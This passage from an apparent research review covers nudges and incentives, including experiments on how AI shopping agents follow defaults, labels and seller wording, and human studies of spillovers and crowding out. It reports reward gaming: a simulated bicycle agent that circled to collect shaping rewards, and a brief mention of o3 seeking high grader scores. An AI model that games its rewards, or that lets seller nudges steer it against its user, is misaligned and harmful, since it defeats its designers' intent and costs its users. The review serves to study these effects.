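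The models probably did not choose the task for the money. Threats of punishment also made them more likely to choose a task, whereas an agent that compares payoffs would normally avoid a task if failing at it carried a penalty. The models may have taken both the offers and the threats as signs that somebody wanted that task done. Offering various amounts for both tasks would help to settle this, because an agent that wants money should choose the task that pays more.

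None of these experiments actually rewarded the models. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should satisfy AI systems' preferences when doing so is easy, and stop if a system is caught acting dangerously. Its main candidate for such a preference is some form of reward-seeking. The proposal is not based on an experiment. The results from Zhou and Ackerman suggest that it may fail when the reward is an outcome a model merely prefers when asked, but the o3 results make it more plausible when the reward is a high score from a grader.

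A shop's offer to a customer's AI assistant differs from a tip because the customer gets the benefit. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models choose between pairs of products on a realistic shopping site and placed one of ten messages under a product's name. Two messages offered free shipping or a second item for free, and others called the product a best seller or a limited edition. In a comparison group of 30 people, such messages changed the chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points and a lower price changed it by 9.4. The models' responses to messages, prices, ratings and the order of products were often three to ten times as large, and some exceeded 90 points. These figures combine the incentives with the other messages, so they do not isolate the effect of an offer. But the models did respond to prices, so the shoe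 shop's coupon would probably work on them too, as a saving for the customer.

### Choosing a basket

Messages on a shopping site may contain useful information, so it's hard to tell whether a model that follows them is choosing badly. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) therefore used a game in which the value of each choice is known. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had developed the game for people, and the new study compares the behaviour of 14 models with their human data.

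The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. For example, the five types might be worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. A basket contains between 0 and 10 prizes of each type, but the numbers are hidden. The player can reveal them one at a time, usually for 2 points each, and then picks a basket. The score is the value of the basket minus the points spent revealing numbers.

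A good player looks only where the information is worth the points spent on it. If one basket holds 8 of the 17-point prize and another holds 5, they differ by 51 points on that row, so it makes sense to spend 10 points checking the row in all five baskets. The same difference on a 1-point row is worth only 3 points. Picking a basket at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns about 184.

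In the default condition, the game offers the player the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what they are worth. People picked this basket 51 percent of the time when the game did not offer it, and 88 percent of the time when it did. With the offer, seven of the models picked it between 94 and 100 percent of the time. Other conditions suggested a random basket or made one row cheaper to reveal:

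| Nudge | People who followed it | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88% | 94–100% for seven models |
| Random basket suggested before the choice | 35% | Significantly more often for eight models |
| Random extra basket suggested after a first choice | 25% | 42–77% for many models, but 7% for o3 Mini and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Lower cost for a row that is not the most valuable | 57% started there | 83–100% for eight models |

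Three of the stronger reasoning models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people on any of these nudges.

Always taking the default does not by itself show poor judgement. According to *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, the earlier version of the study, four models that did so earned 179.5 points, while people earned 174.9. The default was usually a good basket, and accepting it avoided the points lost by looking. The results with suggestions are better evidence of poor judgement, because the suggested basket was random. With suggestions, people scored 171 to 174 points, about the same as without them, but most models scored only 137 to 166. Some of these models also scored poorly without suggestions, so the nudge does not account for the whole gap between models and people.

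Revealing a number in one row deducts 1 point instead of 3. This changes the player's payoffs, so it isn't a pure choice-architecture nudge.

More reasoning made models less responsive to most of the nudges. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99 percent of the time, but with medium reasoning it did so less often than people did. In the condition with a default, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning about 100 times as much. A company that runs thousands of agents may therefore choose a cheaper setting that leaves them easier to steer.

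### Nudges computed from a model of the chooser

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths also used the game to design *optimal nudges*. They model a person who weighs the benefit of looking at another number against its cost. The designer can reveal a few numbers for free at the start, and searches for those that would give this person the highest expected score. Like reward modification, this is a bilevel problem, but the designer adds information instead of rewards and wants the person, not a principal, to earn as much as possible.

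In the test, players always saw six numbers at the start. Three of them were random. The other three were random as well, or the most extreme in the table, or the ones the model recommended. Cherep and colleagues gave the same nudges to LLMs, with these average scores:

| Player | Random | Extreme | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 163 | 170 | 175 |
| GPT-5 | 172 | 177 | 180 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 157 | 162 | 176 |
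| Claude 3 Haiku | 149 | 152 | 161 |

GPT-4o Mini did not benefit and stayed between 130 and 138 points. It often lost many points by revealing whole rows or columns, so better information at the start probably helped it little.

Cherep and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring the nudges to the models, but for the stronger reasoning models, the tailored nudges were hardly better than those designed for people. By contrast, the reward schedules by Dezfouli and colleagues lost most of their effect when trained on one kind of chooser and used on another. This is probably because useful information helps any competent chooser, while a misleading schedule has to exploit a particular chooser's habits. Designers may therefore need a less exact model of the chooser to help it than to steer it.

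### More reasoning can strengthen a nudge

Reasoning does not weaken every nudge. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 AI agents in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent used the website through a browser and chose one of two products in each of six categories, which gave 21,600 choices. Some agents found a product already selected, and others saw a label marking one product as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. Half of the agents had reasoning switched off, and the other half had it set to high. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so agents would choose the promoted product half the time if the nudge had no effect.

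| Condition | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | 50% | 49% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Label about customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Reasoning therefore weakened the effect of the default and slightly strengthened that of the social cue. Halimeh and colleagues relate this to the distinction between automatic and reflective thinking in people. A default works best on someone who doesn't think about the choice, while a social cue works only if the person notices and considers it.

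The effect of reasoning varied widely between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning lowered acceptance of the default from 84 to 48 percent, which removed the default's effect. In GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the share who followed the label from 91 to 99 percent. In general, reasoning weakened defaults mainly in the larger models and strengthened the label's effect mainly in the smaller ones, though the larger models had little room to follow the label more often. The researchers had not predicted this pattern. The 3,600 agents were repeated runs of only six models, so the results are precise for those models but weaker evidence about others.

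It may be reasonable for an agent to follow the label, since the customer had expressed no preference between the products and satisfied buyers are some evidence of quality. On Hansen's account, described earlier, the label may not be a nudge, because it provides information. Preselection provides less information about a product's quality, but even here the customer lost nothing that the experiment could measure. To show harm, a study would need to give the agent a clear goal, such as finding the cheapest milk, and promote a product that conflicts with that goal.

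### Mecha-nudges on Etsy

Sellers on real websites can adapt to AI agents without running experiments of this kind. Frey and Ethayarajh call a change in presentation a *mecha-nudge* if it systematically influences AI agents without making the choice noticeably harder for people. They looked for mecha-nudges in over six million product listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers, by comparing listings created before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

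They asked GPT-5-mini whether it would select or pass over each listing, and balanced the sample so that both decisions were equally common. They then trained a smaller model to predict these decisions from the text. Without the text, it can only give each decision a probability of 50 percent. If it reads the text and gives the correct decision a probability of q, the text has provided

1 + log₂ q bits of usable information.

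A probability of 0.5 gives 0 bits, 0.8 gives 0.68, and certainty gives 1. The older listings averaged 0.645 bits, which left room for an increase of 0.355. The newer ones averaged 0.143 bits more, or 40 percent of the possible increase. This is roughly the same as raising the probability of the correct decision from 78 to 86 percent.

Several checks make some simple explanations less likely. When Frey and Ethayarajh had GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings without changing the facts, the measure rose by only 0.019 bits, so AI-assisted writing alone does not seem to explain the change. Descriptions of medicines, which follow standard templates, showed no increase. Controlling for prices, reviews and discounts reduced the estimate only to 0.117 bits. In a study with people, the newer listings contained 0.015 bits less information about the participants' choices, a difference that could be due to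 chance.

A higher figure means that AI agents' decisions, including decisions to pass, are easier to predict from the text, not that the agents select more of the newer products. The word "junk", for example, makes a rejection easier to predict. The same model judged all the listings, including those written before anyone could have had that model in mind.

The data cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change either. No one assigned sellers at random to write for AI agents, and the sellers and products of 2021 differ from those of 2025 in ways the researchers may not have been able to measure. They collected the listings in November 2025, so the sample includes only those older listings that were still online then.

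The seller's intention is even harder to establish. One seller may have written a clear description to attract AI agents, another may have copied a successful competitor, and a third may have wanted to save human buyers a question. All three could produce the same text. For this reason, Frey and Ethayarajh define mecha-nudges by their effect and do not require intent. An experiment that changed the wording of randomly chosen listings could establish how it affects shopping agents, but finding out why sellers chose their wording would take other evidence, such as interviews or records of how they wrote their listings.

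## What happens to behaviour the nudge did not target?

The experiments described so far mostly measured whether agents did what the principal wanted, and rarely what else changed. A customer who buys shoes with a coupon may spend less on socks, uninstall the shop's app to avoid its pop-ups, or wait for another coupon before buying again. Such spillovers can cancel the benefit of a nudge, though some are harmless or even useful. Most of the evidence on substitution and annoyance concerns choice-architecture nudges, while the clearest cases of agents exploiting a scheme involve payments.

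### Why the optimiser misses spillovers

In the optimisation problems above, a side effect affects the solution only if it changes the principal's expected reward, uses up some of the budget, or makes the agent more likely to reach states where the reward or the budget use differs.

Suppose an app is meant to reduce the fees its users pay. It can send a reminder to 100 users who would otherwise forget a credit card bill and each pay a late fee of 20 dollars. After the reminder, all of them pay on time, but 40 have too little money in their bank accounts, so paying the bill causes an overdraft that costs each of them 30 dollars.

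| What the model contains | Whom the app reminds | Predicted saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late fees | All 100 users | $2,000 | $800 |
| Late fees and overdraft fees | All 100 users | $800 | $800 |
| Both fees and each user's bank balance | The 60 users with enough money | $1,200 | $1,200 |

Counting the overdraft fees corrects the prediction, but the app can't act on it until the state includes the bank balance. Without the balance, the optimiser can't distinguish the two kinds of user. A better algorithm would not help, because the first model already has the best solution to the problem as stated.

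If the app used a payment instead of a reminder, its budget would include part of this cost. A user who foresees that paying the bill on time will lead to a 10-dollar loss from the overdraft would have to be offered at least 10 dollars, and the optimiser would count that amount against the budget. A reminder requires no such payment, so the user's loss does not count against the budget. Even a payment would not reflect costs that the user overlooks or that fall on somebody else.

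The principal can't put everything into the model, because ten yes-or-no facts about each user would turn every state into 1,024 states. The principal has to know which facts matter, and learning this requires experiments that measure more than the targeted behaviour.

### Substitution

The example simplifies a real experiment. Medina (2021), in *Side Effects of Nudging*, studied users of a financial management platform in Brazil, some of whom received reminders of upcoming credit card payments. The reminders were choice-architecture nudges, with no reward for paying on time. They reduced late fees by 14 percent but increased overdraft fees by 9 percent. The increase was concentrated among users who had overdrawn before, who paid 5 percent more in total fees, while the other users paid 15 percent less. According to an earlier analysis in the trial's registry entry, *Selective Attention in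 Consumer Finance* (2018), 31 percent of the users who avoided a late payment incurred overdraft fees instead.

The platform could therefore have done better by sending reminders only to users without a history of overdrafts. Mentioning what an overdraft costs might also help. Alan, Cemalcılar and colleagues (2015), in *Unshrouding Effects on Demand for a Costly Add-on*, tested text messages on 108,000 customers of a Turkish bank that charged 60 percent interest on overdrafts. Messages that mentioned overdrafts without a price, a choice-architecture nudge, increased overdraft use. Messages that advertised a large discount, a price incentive, reduced it. The discount may have reminded customers that overdrafts are expensive.

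A trial in the United Kingdom shows how substitution can cancel a nudge's benefit completely. Credit card customers can usually set up an automatic payment of the full balance, a fixed amount or only the minimum due. Someone who owes £1,000 at 18.9 percent interest and pays only the minimum needs 18 and a half years to clear the debt, because the minimum shrinks with the balance. Paying a fixed £25 a month clears it in about five years. *The semblance of success in nudging consumers* (Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested a form that left out the minimum option. Customers could still get the same result by entering a fixed amount of £5 or less, or by phoning the lender, so this was a choice-architecture nudge.

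The trial covered 40,708 new cards. At first, the nudge seemed to work very well. The share of customers with automatic minimum payments fell from 36.9 to 9.6 percent, and after six months the share who paid exactly the minimum was 23 percent lower than in the control group. From the change in enrolment alone, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues would have predicted a 4.5 percent fall in debt, which is about £88 per card. The results after seven monthly statements were very different:

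| Average per card | Control group | Effect of the nudge | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic payments so far | £574 | +£27 | +£7 to +£48 |
| Manual payments so far | £712 | −£19 | −£46 to +£9 |
| All payments so far | £1,277 | +£7 | −£25 to +£38 |
| Remaining debt | £1,963 | +£4 | −£30 to +£38 |

The interval for debt excludes a reduction of £88. Many customers chose fixed amounts only slightly above the minimum, and the minimum caught up as their balances grew. Customers with automatic payments also made smaller manual payments. Some customers left the form without setting up any automatic payment, which helps explain why missed payments rose by about 15 percent, from 0.19 to 0.22 per card.

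The most likely reason is that customers had no money to spare. Half of the 3,753 cardholders whose bank accounts the researchers could see had almost no cash left at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card. A nudge that changes how these people pay doesn't give them more money to pay with. The results cover only about six months, so they don't rule out a small effect later on.

A second lender stopped its trial after a week because it was concerned about the large effect on enrolment, but enrolment turned out to be a misleading measure. Few researchers measure outcomes that could offset a nudge's intended effect. Guttman-Kenney and colleagues cite a review of 174 papers on nudges, of which only 12 did so.

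Nudges can also affect people who did not need them. *Perverse Nudges*, a policy brief on credit card debt, reports that new warnings about late and minimum payments led some borrowers who had been paying their full balance to pay less. The warnings were choice-architecture nudges, although under Hansen's stricter definition they were only information. A borrower who sees the consequences of paying the minimum may take the minimum as a suggested amount.

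### When substitution does little harm

People who save more because of a nudge might borrow more to make up for it. Medina and Pagel (2023), in *Does Saving Cause Borrowing*, tested this in an experiment with 3.1 million customers of the Mexican bank Banorte. About 2.7 million of them received text messages encouraging them to save, sent every week or two for seven weeks. The messages offered no payment, so they too were choice-architecture nudges.

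Medina and Pagel used a machine-learning method to predict from customers' characteristics who would respond most. Among the top quarter, those with a credit card cut their spending by 7.8 percent and increased their bank balances by 5.1 percent, while their card debt did not change measurably. Borrowing each extra peso they saved would have cost them about 3 centavos in interest in the first month. The data rule out an increase in interest of more than about 0.3 centavos.

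This result doesn't cover all 3.1 million people. But the World Bank's *Do saving nudges cause borrowing*, an earlier summary of the experiment, reports that the other three quarters of customers did not save more, so they had no extra saving to finance. Customers who did save more spent less, and their cash withdrawals fell more than their card purchases. The experiment did not measure which purchases people gave up or how much they missed them.

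Customers who already had card debt did not use their new savings to pay it off, although the average card charged 35.2 percent interest and the bank accounts paid none. At those rates, someone who keeps 1,000 pesos in the bank instead of repaying a card loses about 350 pesos a year. Medina and Pagel think that people keep savings and debts in separate mental accounts, which would explain why these customers neither borrowed more nor repaid what they owed. A message that encouraged people with card debt to repay it might have helped them more.

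Borrowing can also rise for good reasons. A 2009 US law banned lenders from offering students gifts for applying for a credit card on or near a campus. *When Nudges Spill Over*, by Brown, Grodzicki and Medina, calls the restrictions a nudge because students could still get a card. In this report's terms, the gift was a small payment for taking an action, and the law removed it along with much of the marketing around it. The study therefore concerns a mixture of payments and choice architecture.

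Brown and colleagues used records from a large public university to compare students who were already on campus with new students, who decide on their loans before lenders can reach them there. After the change, student loan balances rose by 210 dollars a year, or about 8 percent, among students already on campus relative to new students. The increase was 454 dollars, or 15 percent, among students from the poorest quarter of postcodes, and there was no effect in the richest quarter.

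Brown and colleagues estimate that the law made students better off overall, though a principal that wanted them to have less debt might consider it a failure. Student loans charge less interest than credit cards, and many students with card debt could have taken out a cheaper loan. The estimate is based on a model of borrowing and a survey in which students with poor financial knowledge were more likely to owe money on a card. Brown and colleagues also found that grades rose by 2 percent and on-time graduation by nearly 10 percent among students from poorer areas, relative to those from the richest areas.

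The welfare estimate is less certain than the rise in loans. The survey took place years after the law, so the estimate assumes that students' financial mistakes had not become much worse in the meantime. The comparison of grades also assumes that students from rich and poor areas would otherwise have followed the same trend, which is doubtful so soon after a financial crisis.

### Do nudges replace stronger policies?

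Substitution may also affect which policies people support. In a survey experiment with 201 people, 70 percent supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer. Support fell to 55 percent when respondents could also choose a default that enrolled households in a renewable energy plan. The default is a choice-architecture nudge, and respondents considered it without experiencing it.

Further experiments in the same series suggest that people see the nudge as a painless replacement for the tax. In one, which described the tax as costly for households, support for the tax fell from 45 to 26 percent when the green default was available, but stayed at 44 percent when the alternative was a default for retirement saving. In another, support for the tax was 60 percent when people considered the green default first, and 72 percent when they also learned how little the default would reduce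 emissions. This information did not make the default less popular.

It is much less clear whether this happens in real politics. *The real world of policymaking*, a reply to critics of nudging, argues that such surveys show nothing about legislation, which has its own complicated procedures. A nudge may even alert policymakers to a problem and so increase support for stronger measures. Hallsworth (2023), in *Behavioral public policy in practice*, adds that people who design nudges for governments also develop and promote larger reforms. Hallsworth works for the Behavioural Insights Team, which does this kind of work, so the account is first-hand but not neutral.

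One of the surveys partly addresses the objection. Its respondents were 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom said they had held a job in which they influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76 percent when the tax came first and 59 percent when the nudge came first. This shows that experience does not prevent the effect in a survey, but spending a few minutes on a questionnaire is very different from negotiating a law for months.

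Research on voluntary action has found little sign of a trade-off. *Moderating spillover* (Sparkman, Attari and Weber, 2021) reports that thinking about one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy. It did so only under certain conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals instead of industry. In a four-year study described in Anthropocene Magazine's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause* (2026), people who did more for the climate also supported climate policies more, but increasing their personal efforts one year did not change their support the next. Neither study tested a nudge or a payment. The findings make it less likely that small steps generally satisfy people's wish to act, but they don't contradict the evidence that people prefer a painless policy when they can choose one.

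### Annoyance and avoidance

A reminder takes up people's attention even when it doesn't change their behaviour, and it may make them feel guilty or pressured. *The hidden costs of nudging* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2016) measured this in two experiments with DanChurchAid, a Danish charity, using choice-architecture nudges aimed at previous donors.

In the first experiment, 17,391 people received an e-mail asking for a donation within ten days. Half were due to get a reminder a week later if they had neither donated nor unsubscribed.

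| | One e-mail | E-mail and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gave | 0.35% (30 people) | 0.53% (46 people) |
| Unsubscribed | 2.14% (186 people) | 3.67% (318 people) |

For every additional donor, the charity lost about eight additional subscribers. The increase in donors could be due to chance (p = 0.066), but the increase in unsubscriptions almost certainly is not. The reminder pays off only if an additional donation is worth more than about eight times the future donations the charity loses with each subscriber. If the charity counted only donations, it would see the reminder as a success and miss this loss.

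The reminder may have raised unsubscriptions partly because a second e-mail contains a second unsubscribe link. The later experiment avoids this problem by sending each of its 43,591 participants just one e-mail, which said that the charity usually writes about once a month. For a third of them, it added that they would get only one e-mail in the next three months. This reduced the unsubscription rate from 0.49 to 0.30 percent and had no measurable effect on donations. Since the e-mails were otherwise the same, people must have been leaving partly to avoid messages they expected later.

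Damgaard and Gravert explain this with a model in which each message has a fixed annoyance cost. A person stays on the list as long as the expected pleasure of giving in response to later messages outweighs the annoyance. The model matches the observed rates of giving and unsubscribing when the cost is about 13 Danish kroner (2.35 dollars) per message, or about three minutes' pay at the average wage. They conclude that the average recipient is worse off with a reminder, because so few people give. The charity's net gain, after the donations it later loses, is only about 1 krone per recipient.

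These amounts depend heavily on the model, which assumes that every message annoys everyone equally. The average cost is lower if the few people who unsubscribe are unusually easy to annoy, and higher if many annoyed people never get round to unsubscribing. The estimate of lost donations is also uncertain, because the drop in giving did not differ by a statistically significant amount between subscribers and unsubscribers.

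An optimiser could account for avoidance if the MDP had a state for people who have unsubscribed and each message raised the chance of entering it. The principal would then send fewer messages, because each one puts later donations at risk. It would still ignore the annoyance of those who stay, unless it cared about the recipients' welfare as well as its own income.

### Strategic response

The donors in the second experiment took future messages into account. An agent can also anticipate future payments, although the action-nudge model assumes that it does not. Suppose 20 of a shop's 100 customers hesitate at the delivery page and buy only if they get a two-dollar coupon. The shop makes 10 dollars on a sale before the coupon, so it gains 20 × 8 = 160 dollars. If the other 80 customers, who would buy anyway, learn to hesitate too, the shop loses 80 × 2 = 160 dollars on their coupons, which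 cancels the gain.

An agent can do even better if it can return to the same state and collect the payment again. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal that is worth 10 to it. To encourage progress, the principal pays 1 for each step towards the goal and takes nothing away for a step back. Finishing is worth 11. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping back and forth forever is worth

0.99 + 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + … = 0.99/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 49.7.

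The agent therefore never finishes. Any payment above roughly 0.2 per step has the same effect. Exact payments to a consistent agent, as described earlier, would not cause this problem.

The agent can also discover this by trial and error. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. The program learned to ride in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal. Although no money was involved, the added reward modified the reward function of the MDP.

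The standard remedy is to make the added rewards cancel out over a loop. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, the agent loses whatever it gained by moving towards the goal when it moves back. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that rewards of this form do not change which policy is best for the agent.

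The remedy is therefore useful for helping a program learn faster, but not for getting an agent that already plans well to change its policy. It also requires negative rewards, which the action-nudge model rules out. A principal that can only give positive rewards could instead reward each step once. To plan for this, it would have to include in the state which rewards the agent has already received, which makes the problem larger.

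People have found similar loops. According to the historian Michael Vann, the French colonial government in Hanoi tried to get rid of the city's rats in 1902 by announcing that it would pay residents for each rat tail they handed in. Officials then noticed live rats without tails. Some residents had cut off the tails and released the animals, which could go on breeding, and others were raising rats for the bounty. The government ended the scheme.

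Paying for whole rats would have stopped people from releasing them, but not from raising them. A lower bounty could have made rat farming unprofitable, but it would have reduced the number of rats only if catching a wild rat was cheaper than raising one.

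## Do small rewards weaken motives people already had?

A payment can make people less willing to do something they already had reasons to do, an effect called crowding out. This matters for action nudges because principals try to make them as small as possible, and some of the best-known evidence of crowding out comes from very small payments. However, recent studies of payments for conservation have mostly found that people keep the motives they already had.

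### A reward that changes when somebody pays

The MDP models above add the payment to an original reward that stays the same. Savas and colleagues, for example, express the agent's "intrinsic motivation" as a reward function and treat incentives as additional rewards. A payment of 2 therefore always makes an action worth 2 more to the agent. With crowding out, the original reward Ra(s, a) falls by some amount m(s, a) whenever the payment c(s, a, t) is positive, so the agent values the action at

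Q(s, a, t) − m(s, a) + c(s, a, t).

A payment smaller than m makes the action less attractive than no payment at all.

Suppose a charity asks 100 students to spend an afternoon collecting donations. All of them value staying at home at 4. Sixty value collecting at 5, so they would do it for nothing, and the other 40 value it at 3.50. The charity can't tell them apart and offers everyone the same payment. If m is 2, this is how many students collect:

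| Payment | If the payment is simply added | If any payment lowers the original reward by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.50 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 |

A charity that relied on the additive model would offer 0.60 and lose all its volunteers.

The harm can also outlast the payment. If the students' original motive returns as soon as the payment ends, 60 of them collect again. If it doesn't, even the keenest students now value collecting at 3, and nobody comes. A charity that paid 3 for four afternoons would have gained 160 student afternoons, but would then lose 60 each afternoon and be worse off overall by the third afternoon without payment.

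Whether payments backfire depends largely on whether the loss of motivation comes all at once. If the students lost motivation worth 40 cents for every dollar they received, each dollar would still add 60 cents to the value of collecting. Payments would be less effective than the principal expected, but they would never backfire.

### Paying too little

In *Pay Enough*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) looked for a sudden drop of this kind in two experiments. In the first, 160 students at the University of Haifa received 60 shekels each to answer 50 questions from a kind of IQ test, and three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer. In the second, pairs of high-school students collected donations door to door, and two of the three groups were promised a percentage of what they raised. In the table, "little or no effort" means fewer than 16 correct answers or no donations.

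| Task | Extra payment | Average result | Little or no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ test | None | 28.4 correct | 6 of 40 students |
| IQ test | 0.1 shekels per correct answer | 23.1 correct | 11 of 40 |
| IQ test | 1 shekel | 34.7 correct | None |
| IQ test | 3 shekels | 34.1 correct | None |
| Donations | None | 239 shekels | 3 of 30 pairs |
| Donations | 1 percent | 154 shekels | 9 of 30 |
| Donations | 10 percent | 219 shekels | 2 of 30 |

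In both experiments, the smallest payment led to worse results than no payment. On the IQ test, where the smallest payment was about 3 US cents per answer, larger payments raised scores above the unpaid level. But in the donation experiment, a 10 percent share only brought the total back to roughly what unpaid students collected.

The evidence for the drop is fairly weak. The difference between the smallest payment and no payment has a p-value of 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second. Much of the difference comes from students who hardly tried. Without those who had fewer than 16 correct answers, the averages on the IQ test are 33.1 with no payment and 30.7 with the smallest payment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores also varied a lot within each group. According to a reanalysis quoted by Decision Science News, the largest difference between two groups'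 medians was 13 answers, no more than the difference between the first and third quartiles of the group that earned 1 shekel.

Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students to act as principals. Each earned 1 shekel for every correct answer by a matched student, and could pass on 0.1 shekels of it to that student as an incentive. Forty-six chose to pay. Going by the averages, this left them with 0.9 × 23.1 = 20.8 shekels instead of 28.4. They evidently expected the payment to add to the students' existing motivation, as in the additive model.

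### Fines at day-care centres

The most famous study in this field concerns a fine, which is a negative payment. The action-nudge model doesn't allow negative payments, but reward modification does. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. At the start of week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were more than ten minutes late. These centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

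| Average late pick-ups per centre and week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 5–16, whole period of the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness rose in all six centres and stayed high after the fine had ended.

Crowding out is one possible explanation. Before the fine, parents may have thought the teacher was doing them a favour and felt guilty about taking advantage. Afterwards, they may have thought of the extra time as a service they could buy. If the fine removed guilt that a parent would have paid 15 shekels to avoid, being late became cheaper, because the fine was only 10. But this doesn't explain why lateness stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest an additional social norm, "once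 a commodity, always a commodity".

Gneezy and Rustichini's other main explanation leaves the parents' motives unchanged. The contract did not say what would happen to parents who were often late. Suppose a parent thought that each late pick-up carried a 2 percent chance of losing the place at the centre, which would be as bad as losing 1,000 shekels. Each late pick-up would then have an expected cost of 20 shekels. A fine of 10 suggests that nothing worse will happen, so the expected cost falls, and it falls again when the fine ends. In an MDP, this would be a change in the agent's beliefs about the consequences of an action. They conclude that they can't tell from their data which of the two explanations is right.

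Other researchers have questioned whether the data are reliable. The economist Ariel Rubinstein, quoted in a 2005 Econlib post, found that nobody had checked the research assistants' records for accuracy, and he was not allowed to talk to the teachers. Nick Brown, quoted in the blog post *Freakonomics asks why is there so much fraud in academia* (2024), doubts that the study took place exactly as described, partly because the number of children at each centre never seems to change. This second objection is weak because the paper gives only one figure for each centre, which may be the number enrolled.

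After Rubinstein's criticism, Gneezy and Rustichini repeated the study and arranged for him to be able to call the managers. Their short draft, *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), reports the same pattern at ten centres over 18 weeks. This time they recorded each family separately. Lateness increased most in families that had often been late before the fine, and it rose significantly further after the fine ended. Guilt alone is hard to accept as the explanation, because the families who were late most often before the fine presumably felt the least guilty. However, a replication by the same researchers removes less doubt than an independent one would.

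Readers of the blog post also mention an online survey in which people imagined such a fine and said it would make them late less often. This is weak evidence of what they would actually do. The students who acted as principals were also confident in their incorrect predictions of how others would respond to a tiny payment.

### After the reward ends

Psychologists have mostly studied what people do after a reward ends. Gneezy and Rustichini's 1998 paper describes Edward Deci's classic 1971 experiment, in which college students played with a puzzle in three sessions. In the second session, only one group earned money for solving it. In the third, nobody earned money, and the students who had earned it before spent less of their free time on the puzzle.

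Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies. They measured how much people chose to continue with an activity when they were free to stop:

| Condition for receiving the reward | Effect on free choice (d) |
|---|---|
| Working on the task | −0.40 |
| Completing the task | −0.36 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 |

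An effect of −0.40 means that the average person who received a reward was less motivated than about 66 percent of those who did not. The effect on people's reported interest in the task was smaller, at −0.15 when they were rewarded for working on it and −0.17 when they were rewarded for completing it. Rewarding people with praise increased their motivation.

An earlier meta-analysis by Judy Cameron and David Pierce found that the negative effect was minimal and mostly unimportant for schools. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, call that analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. The two sides disagree partly because an overall average can hide opposite effects. If praise raises motivation and money lowers it, a review that combines them may find almost no effect. Results also depend on who was studied. *Reward Prediction-Error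 Fidelity* (2026) notes that the effect in the 1999 meta-analysis was stronger in children than in college students. It also cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect was close to zero.

Action nudges have the features that the laboratory studies link to weaker motivation. In the research that Gneezy and Rustichini review, motivation did not fall when people received a fixed sum regardless of performance, or when they learned about the reward only after finishing. In Yu and Ho's model, the agent does not expect the nudge, but learns about it before acting and must comply to receive it.

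Evidence from outside psychology laboratories is more reassuring. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined 16 experiments in which 2,894 people who use natural resources made 44,540 decisions about conserving them. Payments increased conservation, and after they stopped, people on average conserved no less than if they had never been paid. According to Monash University's summary, *Do financial rewards improve conservation behaviours or undermine them?*, payments had the largest effect on people who had conserved little before. Many of the experiments were short and took place in controlled settings, so they may have missed changes that develop over years.

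Studies of individual programmes have found similar results. In *No crowding out among those terminated from an ongoing PES program in Colombia*, Blanco, Moros and colleagues found no decline in motives or donations among people who had lost their payments for ecosystem services (PES). *Temporary PES do not crowd-out and may crowd-in* (Moros, Vélez and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on forest conservation in Colombia in which temporary payments may even have strengthened conservation after they ended. Such a lasting benefit would fit the older behaviourist theory that repeatedly rewarding people for a neutral activity makes it attractive in itself.

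But a principal cannot count on such benefits. *Enhancing Weight Loss Programs*, a meta-analysis of financial incentives for losing weight, found a small effect while people were being paid and none afterwards, though few studies followed them after the payments ended. The payments apparently neither damaged people's motives nor left them with better habits.

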